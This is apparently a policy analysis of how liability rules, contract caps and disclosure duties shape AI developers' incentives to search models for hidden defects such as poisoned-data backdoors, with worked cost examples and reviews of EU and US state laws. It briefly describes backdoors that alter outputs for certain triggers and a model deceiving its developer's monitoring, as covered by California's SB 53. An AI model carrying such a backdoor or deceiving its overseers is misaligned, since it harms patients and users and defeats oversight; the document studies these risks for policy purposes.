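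The suit makes joint action riskier whether or not it succeeds, because companies' lawyers must consider the cost of defending against another. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work didn't need to wait for one, and within days OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Congress looks unlikely to grant an exemption soon, as Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

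Unlike an agreement between companies to delay releases, sharing a backdoor scanner does not directly limit what customers can buy, and it would address the spillover problem. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may also discourage joint testing and information sharing, even when they are clearly beneficial. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for such work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

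Clearer guidance may therefore be enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) contains a debate over whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already revising their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) has asked them to explicitly protect joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies could start with the easier part of the problem and state that competitors may share detection methods and test results as long as they make no agreement about prices or release dates.

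## Choosing who is liable and under which rule

If the developer in the example had to pay for all the harm a missed defect causes, it would spend $15.0 million on detection, which is the best amount for society. Liability law is the most direct way to make it pay. A legislator has to choose which firm in the chain should be liable and what a victim has to prove, and either choice can go wrong when the defect is hidden.

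### The firm that can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists generally want liability to fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, the *cheapest preventer*. That firm can compare the price of a precaution with the damages it would avoid. If the law makes someone else liable, that person has to pay or persuade the preventer to act, and the patient in the clinic can't do either.

Anderson describes a survey of cash machine fraud in several countries, which shows how the law shielded Britain's careless banks. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

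A customer can do little about cash-machine fraud beyond guarding a PIN, while a bank can redesign the system. The survey's comparison of countries suggests that the burden of proof can matter as much as the formal rule on who pays. It also gives a reason not to judge firms by their security budgets. But the countries differed in other ways, so the survey can't show how much of the difference in fraud came from the law.

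The liable firm doesn't have to take the precaution itself, as long as it can influence whoever does. After the attacks on Yahoo, Varian proposed charging the cost to the operators of the networks where the attacks originated. Those operators could press their users to install protective software, or include the software with the subscription.

The developer of a closed model can usually prevent a defect at the lowest cost, because it has the weights, the training records and the earlier versions. Trout (2024) argues on these grounds for making developers strictly and exclusively liable for the gravest AI risks. Exclusive liability spares the victim from suing every firm in the chain, but it also removes a reason for the clinic to take care, which matters if the clinic can catch some of the errors.

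### When the user can check the output

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare making the developer of an AI system liable with making its operator liable. Their subject is hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, and their results come from a mathematical model with no data. They assume that:

- An operator, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option worth nothing extra and a risky one worth *V*. With probability *q* the risky option turns out badly. It then does harm *H* to a third party, which is more than *V*, and costs the operator *d* in reputation.
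- The AI's advice rests on sound information with probability *ρ*, and is then correct. Otherwise it is no better than a coin toss, so the advice is right with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2.
- The developer can pay to raise *ρ* above a publicly known baseline, but the operator can't see whether it has done so.
- The operator can check the advice at a cost of *k*, which exposes a hallucination with probability *m*.

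A liable operator bears all the harm, so it checks the advice and chooses between the options as society would want. But the developer then makes no effort to improve accuracy, because customers can't see the improvement and so won't pay for it. If the developer is liable instead, it improves the model until the marginal cost of accuracy reaches *qH*/2, or (1 − *m*)*qH*/2 if it expects the operator to check. But the operator may then follow the advice too readily, because it doesn't pay for the mistakes.

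Operator liability can therefore be the better rule only if it makes operators check and the checks are worth their cost. In the paper's example, where *V* = 4, *d* = 4, *H* = 20, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2, a liable operator checks favourable advice if *ρ* is between about 0.14 and 0.89. Under the paper's formulas, operator liability is better up to a baseline of about 0.65, and developer liability is better above it. The best rule may change as the technology improves, which is a reason to write a review date into any statute.

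Making operators liable would also lead the developer to invest the right amount if operators could see how accurate the model was. But accuracy is hard for them to see, just as it is hard for buyers to see how well a developer has checked for defects. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the operator checked. Operators then check too much, because checking shifts liability to the developer, and courts need proof that the check took place.

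### Defects that a deployer cannot see

Checking a model's output does little to expose a hidden defect. In the paper's illustration, checks stop being worthwhile if they expose fewer than about 11% of hallucinations. A doctor may notice an absurd dose in a summary, but has little chance of noticing a backdoor that makes small changes for certain patients. Making the clinic liable would force it to pay for harm it could do almost nothing to prevent, so the case for developer liability is much stronger for hidden defects than for hallucinations. The clinic should still be liable if it fails to take precautions within its power, such as comparing doses with the original prescription or limiting which records an agent can change.

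Data poisoning makes it harder to choose who is liable because the person most to blame is a criminal who may never be found. Suppose an outsider planted a backdoor through a website that the developer used for training. Of the firms involved, only the developer can filter the training data or search the weights. If the law excused the developer because of the outsider's crime, nobody would have a reason to search.

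Suppose instead that the poison was in the hospital records that the app's maker used for fine-tuning. The app's maker chose those records and, if the base model is open-weight, has the model from both before and after fine-tuning, which a weight comparison requires. If the clinic instead downloaded an altered copy of an open-weight model from a stranger, the cheapest precaution was to get the model from its developer. A statute that always names "the developer" would make the wrong party liable in both of these cases. It could instead place liability on the firm that last trained or altered the model, unless that firm can show that the defect was already there.

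### Negligence and the defect that reasonable tests miss

Negligence requires the victim to prove that the developer was careless, while strict liability requires proof only that the model caused the harm. If reasonable tests would miss a defect, the developer can therefore be liable for the resulting harm under strict liability but not under negligence.

In the example, suppose a court considers a search costing $15.0 million reasonable. A developer that runs this search pays only for its own losses, and its total expected cost is $15.5 million. A developer that searches less must also pay for everyone else's losses, so its expected cost is at least $20.0 million. The developer therefore runs the search, just as it would under strict liability.

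But if a court accepts the industry's habit of spending $3.5 million on detection, the developer will spend $3.5 million, and the victims of a missed defect will get nothing. According to Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. That helps victims only if the standards include a search for hidden defects. A court can also require too much, since the developer in the example would comply with any standard up to about $19.8 million. How well negligence works depends on how well the court understands detection, while strict liability leaves the spending decision to the developer, which knows more than the court.

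The case for strict liability rests largely on the limits of negligence, under which people are liable only if they were careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares building the most advanced AI systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which people are liable however careful they were. In a negligence case after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer ran the usual tests but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood. The usual tests may not be good enough, because AI safety is an unsolved problem.

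In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence and disputes this reading of the law. Courts can treat the release itself as careless. In a 2014 case, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, AI developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that their model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

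The reply is convincing for behaviour that shocks a jury. It is less convincing for a hidden defect, because the developer can truthfully list all the standard tests the model passed. The jury then has to decide whether those tests were enough, which is the question courts are badly equipped to answer.

### Benefits that the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because a developer would have to pay for all the harm its model causes but would collect only part of the benefits. If a company had to pay whenever its medical chatbot suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, it might make the chatbot refuse to suggest diagnoses, even if they helped far more people than they harmed. Lawsuits have probably driven some vaccines off the market in this way.

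Weil answers that if the benefits exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the expected damages, and that governments can subsidise benefits to other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a chatbot handles a particular question. A liable developer would still gain by making the chatbot refuse, so the subsidy would have to reward specific kinds of answer in specific circumstances, which no legislature is likely to manage.

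Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger where useful knowledge can also do harm. Hidden defects are different, because nobody benefits from a backdoor and a developer cannot avoid liability for one by making its chatbot more cautious. The objection still partly applies, because strict liability raises the developer's total expected cost in the example from $8.5 million to $20.0 million. The developer might therefore drop a model that would have earned it $15 million, even if the model was worth far more than that to other people.

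Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability for clear malfunctions would largely avoid the objection, but prefers to change what victims must prove. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, courts could let the jury infer negligence from the behaviour alone, or require the developer to prove that it was careful. Victims would then depend less on expert witnesses, who are hard to find because many have worked for the AI companies or need their permission to test models. This would help the victim of an agent that steals money more than it would help a patient whose garbled dose looks like an ordinary mistake.

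Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to strict liability for another reason. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. When a company's liability insurance also covers their injuries, customers pay for the second policy through higher prices. Even if strict liability makes products safer, it leaves the people it is meant to protect worse off if the added safety is worth less to them than the extra insurance costs.

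Whether strict liability is worth its insurance cost depends on how well negligence works. If courts applying negligence would accept $3.5 million of searching, strict liability brings a net gain of $33.5 million. The expected payments to victims are only $4.5 million, so insuring them would have to be extraordinarily expensive to cancel that gain. If courts would already require $14.0 million of searching, strict liability adds only about $0.1 million, and almost any duplicated insurance would cost more than that.

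### Harm that nobody traces

No rule makes a developer pay for harm that nobody connects to its model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local company is a fairly clear defendant, but the law has not settled whether the American developer is responsible. An Australian mayor considered suing over ChatGPT's false claim that he was involved in a bribery scandal. The claim was in writing and named him, but the case still raised questions about which country's courts and laws applied, and it did not go ahead.

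Suppose that the developer is strictly liable, but victims can trace and prove only some of the $4,500 million that others lose:

| Share of others' losses traced and proved | What the developer stands to lose ($m) | What it spends ($m) | Chance of finding the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 10% | 950 | 6.7 | 74% |
| 30% | 1,850 | 10.0 | 86% |
| 60% | 3,200 | 12.7 | 92% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 15.0 | 95% |

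Liability can be useful even when it is far from complete. A developer that pays for 30% of other people's losses spends $10.0 million on detection, and its underinvestment costs society $3.5 million, compared with $33.5 million if it pays for none of those losses. A court could in principle close the remaining gap by multiplying damages by 3.3.

However, victims trace visible failures more easily than quiet ones, a difference the average obscures. A developer sued only over visible failures will look for the defects that cause them and neglect those that alter a few records without anyone noticing.

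The difficulty of tracing harm to a model can even affect how its developer releases it. Ramakrishnan points out that when customers use a model over a network, the developer can log who did what. With an open-weight model, the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Strict liability could therefore encourage developers to release open weights, which is riskier. A negligence rule partly addresses this, because a jury can treat a risky release as careless.

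### Developers that cannot pay

If the developer in the example can lose at most $1 billion before it is bankrupt, it spends $6.9 million and finds the defect 75% of the time. Harm beyond that limit doesn't affect how much it spends. Once victims can prove 11% of their losses, better tracing doesn't affect its spending either, because the damages already take everything the developer has. The developer spends only $4.8 million if tracing is all or nothing, with victims proving their whole loss in 30% of cases and none of it in the rest.

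Google could pay $5 billion, but younger companies may not be able to, and some conceivable accidents would bankrupt any company. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that unprofitable AI companies are trying to cover legal claims with investors' money and insurance, and that the largest are struggling to buy as much insurance as they want.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability for a firm in this position, because care gives it a chance of escaping liability altogether. In one of his illustrations, a developer has $5 billion, an accident would do $200 billion of harm, and the initial risk is 2%. The developer can choose between three safety programmes:

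| Programme | Cost ($m) | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability ($m) | Society's expected cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it switches to the advanced programme if a court would accept that as reasonable, because it would then spend $50 million and face no liability, whereas staying with the basic one would cost it $60 million. It still will not pay $200 million for the comprehensive programme, which is the one society needs. On these numbers, negligence gives the developer enough incentive to adopt only the advanced programme, although Ramakrishnan writes that it gives a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger ones.

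A less demanding standard can produce more detection when the developer is judgment-proof. In the running example, a developer that can lose only $1,000 million would comply if a court required a $10.5 million search. If the court required a $15 million search, the developer would instead spend $6.9 million and risk bankruptcy.

The prospect of a court judgment can also make a developer more reckless. A company that expects one accident to bankrupt it has little to lose from another, so it may risk releasing a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

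Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophes before they happen. If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been an enormous one, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. How large a catastrophe these damages can cover depends on the number of such near misses. If 1,000 occur for every catastrophe, the developer can pay a thousandth of the cost after each, so the damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times larger than the company could pay for at once, but only up to ten times larger if there are ten. A backdoor that has no effect until an attacker uses it may cause no near misses, so this remedy is weakest for the planted defects that are hardest to find. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen.

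### How liability can reward not looking

A legislator might think it fairest to punish only developers that knew about a defect. In the example, this would be worse than having no liability at all. Suppose that one repair in five fails without anyone noticing, and that the developer releases the repaired model. The developer then compares what it expects to lose if it misses the defect with what it expects to lose if it finds it:

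| Developer pays for others' losses | Loss if it misses the defect ($m) | Expected loss if it finds the defect ($m) | What it spends ($m) | Expected harm to everyone ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 500 | 100 | 2.4 | 70 |
| Only if it had found the defect | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Always | 5,000 | 1,000 | 13.9 | 25 |

In the middle row, finding the defect doubles the developer's expected loss, because the developer is then liable for all the harm if the repair fails. The developer therefore does better by not looking, which raises expected harm from $70 million to $100 million.

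In practice, a court can find that a developer should have looked for defects, but developers still have a reason not to look. Ramakrishnan explains that test records can help plaintiffs prove what caused an injury and show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. This has long discouraged makers of toxic substances from studying their own products. It is more worrying in AI because the companies hold most of the expertise, and no regulator like those for chemicals or cars forces them to investigate.

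Strict liability only partly solves the problem. If it applies in every case but juries triple the damages owed to others when the developer found the defect and failed to remove it, the developer spends $10.9 million instead of $13.9 million. Abolishing punitive damages would remove that distortion, but it would also remove the multiplier that makes up for untraced harm.

A duty to test works by making it more expensive for a developer not to search for defects than to search. Suppose the developer is liable for everyone's losses unless it runs a $13.9 million search and honestly tries to repair what it finds. Complying costs it $16.4 million on average, including its own losses, and falling short costs at least $38.9 million, so it complies and has no reason to fear what the search finds. But somebody has to define an adequate search, or developers will buy the cheapest exercise that qualifies.

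Ramakrishnan suggests several versions of this idea to legislatures. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover the harm or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, a developer could owe extra damages for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used, and its directors could be personally liable. The rule about omitted precautions would soon make a good backdoor scanner standard, since no developer would want to be the one without it. But extra damages mean little to a company that is already bankrupt, and Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must also require investigation in advance, with independent parties to check it.

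### Evidence from other industries

Liability can make products safer when lawsuits reveal information. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private litigators have helped start car recalls by investigating defects. He also cites studies in which reputational damage from lawsuits deterred companies more than the payments did. Both findings somewhat favour a negligence rule, because a plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to investigate what the company knew and decided.

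The vaccine market is evidence of the opposite danger. After Congress shielded vaccine makers from much of their liability, research flourished and companies brought out several new vaccines. All these cases involve products whose failures people could see or whose side effects doctors could study. They suggest that liability will affect AI developers' behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how much more developers would spend looking for defects that rarely appear.

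### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It treats software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software only if that software is developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so open-weight models are not exempt merely because they are free.

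A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The most important provision for hidden defects is a defence that lets a manufacturer escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it gains nothing by not looking. A developer could hardly use the defence for a backdoor that Microsoft's published scanner would have caught, but it would have a good argument if the backdoor was mathematically undetectable.

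The defence depends on the knowledge available at release and during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that can still update its model may have to keep up with new detection methods.

Other provisions help victims with proof:

- Once a victim has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
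- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.
- An outsider's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A developer therefore cannot blame whoever poisoned its data.
- A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer itself, but is not liable for defects in the part it left alone.
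- Victims have three years to sue from when they should have known of the harm, the defect and the firm responsible. The right generally expires after ten years.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. A developer that ran no tests has no results to disclose, so the victim must rely on the other presumptions.

The directive also leaves out much of the harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data that they don't use for work. It covers the patient given the wrong dose, but not the clinic's lost business or a government whose website an agent breaks into. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand must likewise pay for harm to people but not for money their customers lose. If $1,000 million of the $4,500 million in the example qualified, and victims could prove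 all of it, the developer would spend $9.0 million.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered a broader range of damage and made fault easier to prove, but the EU withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the calls for new legislation after recent incidents with AI agents, including harm that systems cause during testing, before any sale. Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving such rules. A Green member who favours them said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

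### American lawsuits and bills

In the United States, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product, which might face stricter rules, or a service. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed. The company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no appeals court will use them to clarify the law.

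Most early cases concern chatbots and users in distress. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI. They allege that it squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model before a Google launch. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and the model had passed. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. State suits can help where each victim has lost too little to hire a lawyer, or doesn't know the cause of the loss.

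Damages can be large. Tufts Now reports that a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, for which it found the company partly responsible. But the crash left wreckage, and the families in the chatbot cases could read what the model had written. The victim of a hidden defect may have nothing to show a lawyer. These cases are therefore better evidence that courts will hear claims against AI developers than that victims of hidden defects could win them.

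Legislatures have mostly responded to the same visible harms. California has given people a right to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and bills in Michigan and Florida proposed similar rights. Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the victim still has to prove negligence. The AI LEAD Act, which U.S. senators introduced in 2025, would let people anywhere in the country sue AI developers under product liability principles. For hidden defects, the important details in such a bill are who has to prove what and whether a developer can defend itself by showing that it didn't know about the defect.

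### Contracts that cap damages

Business customers depend more on their contracts than on any of these laws. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the developer has 1,000 customers, each of which pays $100,000 a year and would lose $1.5 million from a missed defect. The cap reduces the developer's liability from $1.5 billion to $100 million. The developer then spends $4.4 million on detection, instead of the $10.4 million it would spend if it had to compensate its customers in full.

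A cap on liability does not bind the patient, who signed nothing, and under the European directive no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. But that protection covers only the injured person. If the patient sues the app's maker, a cap in the maker's contract with the language model's developer may still limit what the maker can recover from the developer. The developer, which could have found the defect, would then pay little, and the app's maker, which may never have had access to the weights, would pay the rest.

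A large buyer can negotiate a higher cap for this risk. With a cap of ten times the annual fees, the developer in the example would owe its customers up to $1,000 million and would spend $9.0 million on detection. It would probably charge more for the model, but even if it passed on the full $4.6 million of extra detection spending, each customer would pay $4,600 more, while each customer's expected loss would fall by about $7,500.

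## Disclosure duties that do not discourage looking

A law that makes developers announce every hidden defect they find also gives them a reason not to look. The same problem arises with drugs, cars and tobacco. It is worse for AI models because often only the developer can search the weights, so if the developer chooses not to look for a defect, nobody else will find it.

### The value of not knowing

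*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that can pay to learn how much harm its product does to buyers. Mandatory disclosure requires the firm to publish whatever it learns, while voluntary disclosure lets it publish good news and withhold bad news. Buyers know the average risk of such products, but they can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or never looked.

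An invented example shows the effect. A product costs nothing to make, and 100 possible customers value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. It does each buyer either no harm or $40 of harm, with equal probability, and the firm isn't liable. If buyers expect *h* dollars of harm, the firm's best price is (100 − *h*)/2 and its profit is (100 − *h*)²/4.

| What buyers believe | Expected harm ($) | Best price ($) | Profit ($) |
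|---|---|---|---|
| The product is harmless | 0 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Nobody knows | 20 | 40 | 1,600 |
| The product is harmful | 40 | 30 | 900 |

Without a test, the firm earns $1,600. If it tests and has to publish the result, it earns $2,500 or $900, an average of $1,700, so the test is worth $100. If it can hide a bad result and buyers assume it didn't test, it earns $2,500 or $1,600, an average of $2,050, so the test is worth $450. The firm would therefore run a $120 test only if it could hide a bad result.

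Buyers will soon learn to treat silence as an admission that a product is harmful, so under voluntary disclosure every firm will test if it can do so for $120. Knowing which products are harmful is worth $150 per firm to society, which therefore ends up $30 per firm better off than under mandatory disclosure, where nobody tests. But if the test costs $300, firms still run it under voluntary disclosure, and society loses $150 per firm. Polinsky and Shavell also show that either rule can be better. In their model, testing is too expensive for some firms, so buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has bad results or never tested.

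With strict liability, the test is worth $100 under either rule, because the firm pays for the $40 of harm and buyers no longer care about it. With negligence, the test's value again depends on the rule, because a firm that has taken the required care pays nothing for the harm.

The model leaves out repair and harm to third parties, both of which matter for hidden defects. It assumes that a firm that discovers a harm can change its price but can't repair the product, whereas repair is the main reason to search an AI model for defects. It also assumes that all the harm falls on buyers. If a developer isn't liable to the patient in the clinic, publishing the risk to the patient affects sales only if the clinic cares about it. Strict liability removes the difference only if victims can trace the harm and the developer can pay, so in practice a duty to reveal defects will often still discourage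 looking.

### Reporting the search instead of the defect

Suppose the developer in the running example isn't liable to others but has to publish any defect it finds, and the news costs it $100 million in lost business even though it has fixed the defect. As with a delay that costs the same amount, the developer cuts its detection spending from $3.5 million to $2.4 million, and expected harm rises from $50.0 million to $62.5 million. If the news costs $250 million or more, the developer stops looking for defects.

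To make up for the extra harm, publishing each defect would have to prevent about $1.7 billion of harm elsewhere. That is possible if other developers have the same poisoned documents in their training data, but unlikely if the defect is unique to one model.

A duty to publish which tests the developer ran doesn't discourage looking, because finding a defect adds nothing to what the developer must publish. A developer that never looked must also say so, and can no longer pass for one that looked and found nothing. Buyers who value thorough testing can then pay more for models that have had it.

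Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it could safely make them disclose everything they learned. Real testing rules are narrower. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A law that required one particular backdoor scanner would be similarly narrow, and attackers would know which scanner to evade. A better law would let developers choose their methods and require them to describe the search they ran.

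Developers could pad a public list of their tests with cheap ones. Customers who read about a test will also ask what it found, which brings back some of the pressure not to look for defects. Publishing the list therefore works best when developers can report the findings confidentially.

### What breach-notification laws achieved

In 2003, California began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Other American states adopted similar laws at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without one. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) makes this comparison using victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It allows for lasting differences between states, national trends, and changes in income, unemployment and other fraud, and finds that the laws reduced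 identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

The estimate combines any improvement in firms' security with the steps victims take to protect themselves after hearing of a breach, such as freezing their credit. Romanosky and colleagues couldn't just count breaches, because firms report more of them once the law requires it. AI regulators will have the same difficulty, since a rise in reported incidents after a new law may mean only that developers have stopped hiding them.

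Later evidence is mixed. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no longer-term fall in the misuse of stolen data. Kesari (2024) asked which provisions worked, comparing each state that adopted one with a weighted mix of states that had not:

| Provision | Average change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Any breach-notification law | −5.6% |
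| Firms must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Firms must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Firms must notify consumers by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| Firms must report stolen encrypted data if the key was taken too | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the firm judges low-risk | +4.9% |

Results varied between states, and a state that adopts one strict provision may also enforce its other rules more strictly. Still, the figures suggest that it helps to notify an expert body as well as the public, and that making firms report harmless events does not.

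Supporters of these laws expect firms to improve their security for fear of losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang tested whether customers leave in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), which studied Home Depot, an American retailer from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a competing Lowe's with 114 that were farther away, and found no evidence that the stores with a nearby rival lost sales after the news. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 15% in sales, or about 5% in customer visits.

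### What happens when software flaws become public

Software flaws are a closer comparison, because people often find and report them before anyone suffers harm. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if disclosure raised a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 1% to 2.5%, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws.

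Disclosure is expensive for the vendor. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, studied 146 announcements about 18 companies. A vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on the day of the announcement, and the loss was 0.8 percentage points larger if no patch was available. Investors may not recognize the full cost immediately. Ottonello and Rizzo (2024), in *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?*, found that markets reacted slowly to such announcements, although the flaws made attacks on the vendors' customers more likely and slowed those customers' growth.

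For an AI developer worth $50 billion, a 0.6% fall is $300 million. In the running example, a loss of that size would stop the developer from looking if it had to publish what it found. Telang and Wattal also found that investors did not punish a vendor more when an outsider discovered the flaw than when the vendor did. Investors therefore do not reward a company for finding its own flaws, so the law would have to provide that reward.

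Of these findings, the one on repairs probably applies best to hidden defects, at least in closed models. The breach studies apply less well because a company can't notify anyone of harm that nobody has noticed. None of these studies measured whether firms looked less because they would have to report what they found. There is some evidence that firms avoid creating records. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that lawyers who oversee cyberattack investigations sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the record is used in a lawsuit.

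### Whether current laws cover a dormant backdoor

Suppose a developer scans a model before release, finds a backdoor that makes it write insecure code, and removes the backdoor before it does any harm. Does the developer have to tell anyone?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

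- unauthorised access to the weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

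The dormant backdoor fits none of these, even if an intruder planted it by altering the weights. Deception is the only kind that requires no actual harm, but the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A developer may therefore have to report a model that deceives its monitors in ordinary use, but not one that shows the same tendency in an audit. The exclusion keeps useful information from the state, but it also means running the audit creates no duty to report.

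DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law of July 2026 as very similar to California's in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits. The same backdoor would therefore probably go unreported in those states too. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they learn facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred, the same window as in New York (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois shortens this to 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

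Law firms disagree about when parts of the Illinois law take effect. Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects most provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027 and the rules on safety frameworks and audits to take effect separately. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as death or major disruption to critical infrastructure, so the dormant backdoor doesn't count. But these developers must also assess and reduce major risks and document their tests. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, they send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and evaluations around the time of release. A backdoor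 serious enough to create one of these risks should appear in that report.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Must the developer report the dormant backdoor? | Penalty for staying silent about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | No | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not | Probably none |
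| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from 2027 or 2028) | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | Probably not | Probably none |
| EU, AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not as an incident, but perhaps in the model's risk documentation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the omission breaches the documentation or risk duties |

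SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that had found a dangerous backdoor could not claim to have found none, but it could stay silent. Even where reporting is mandatory, American penalties are small. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 caps them at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Penalties of this size will hardly influence a developer that expects bad publicity to cost it $100 million.

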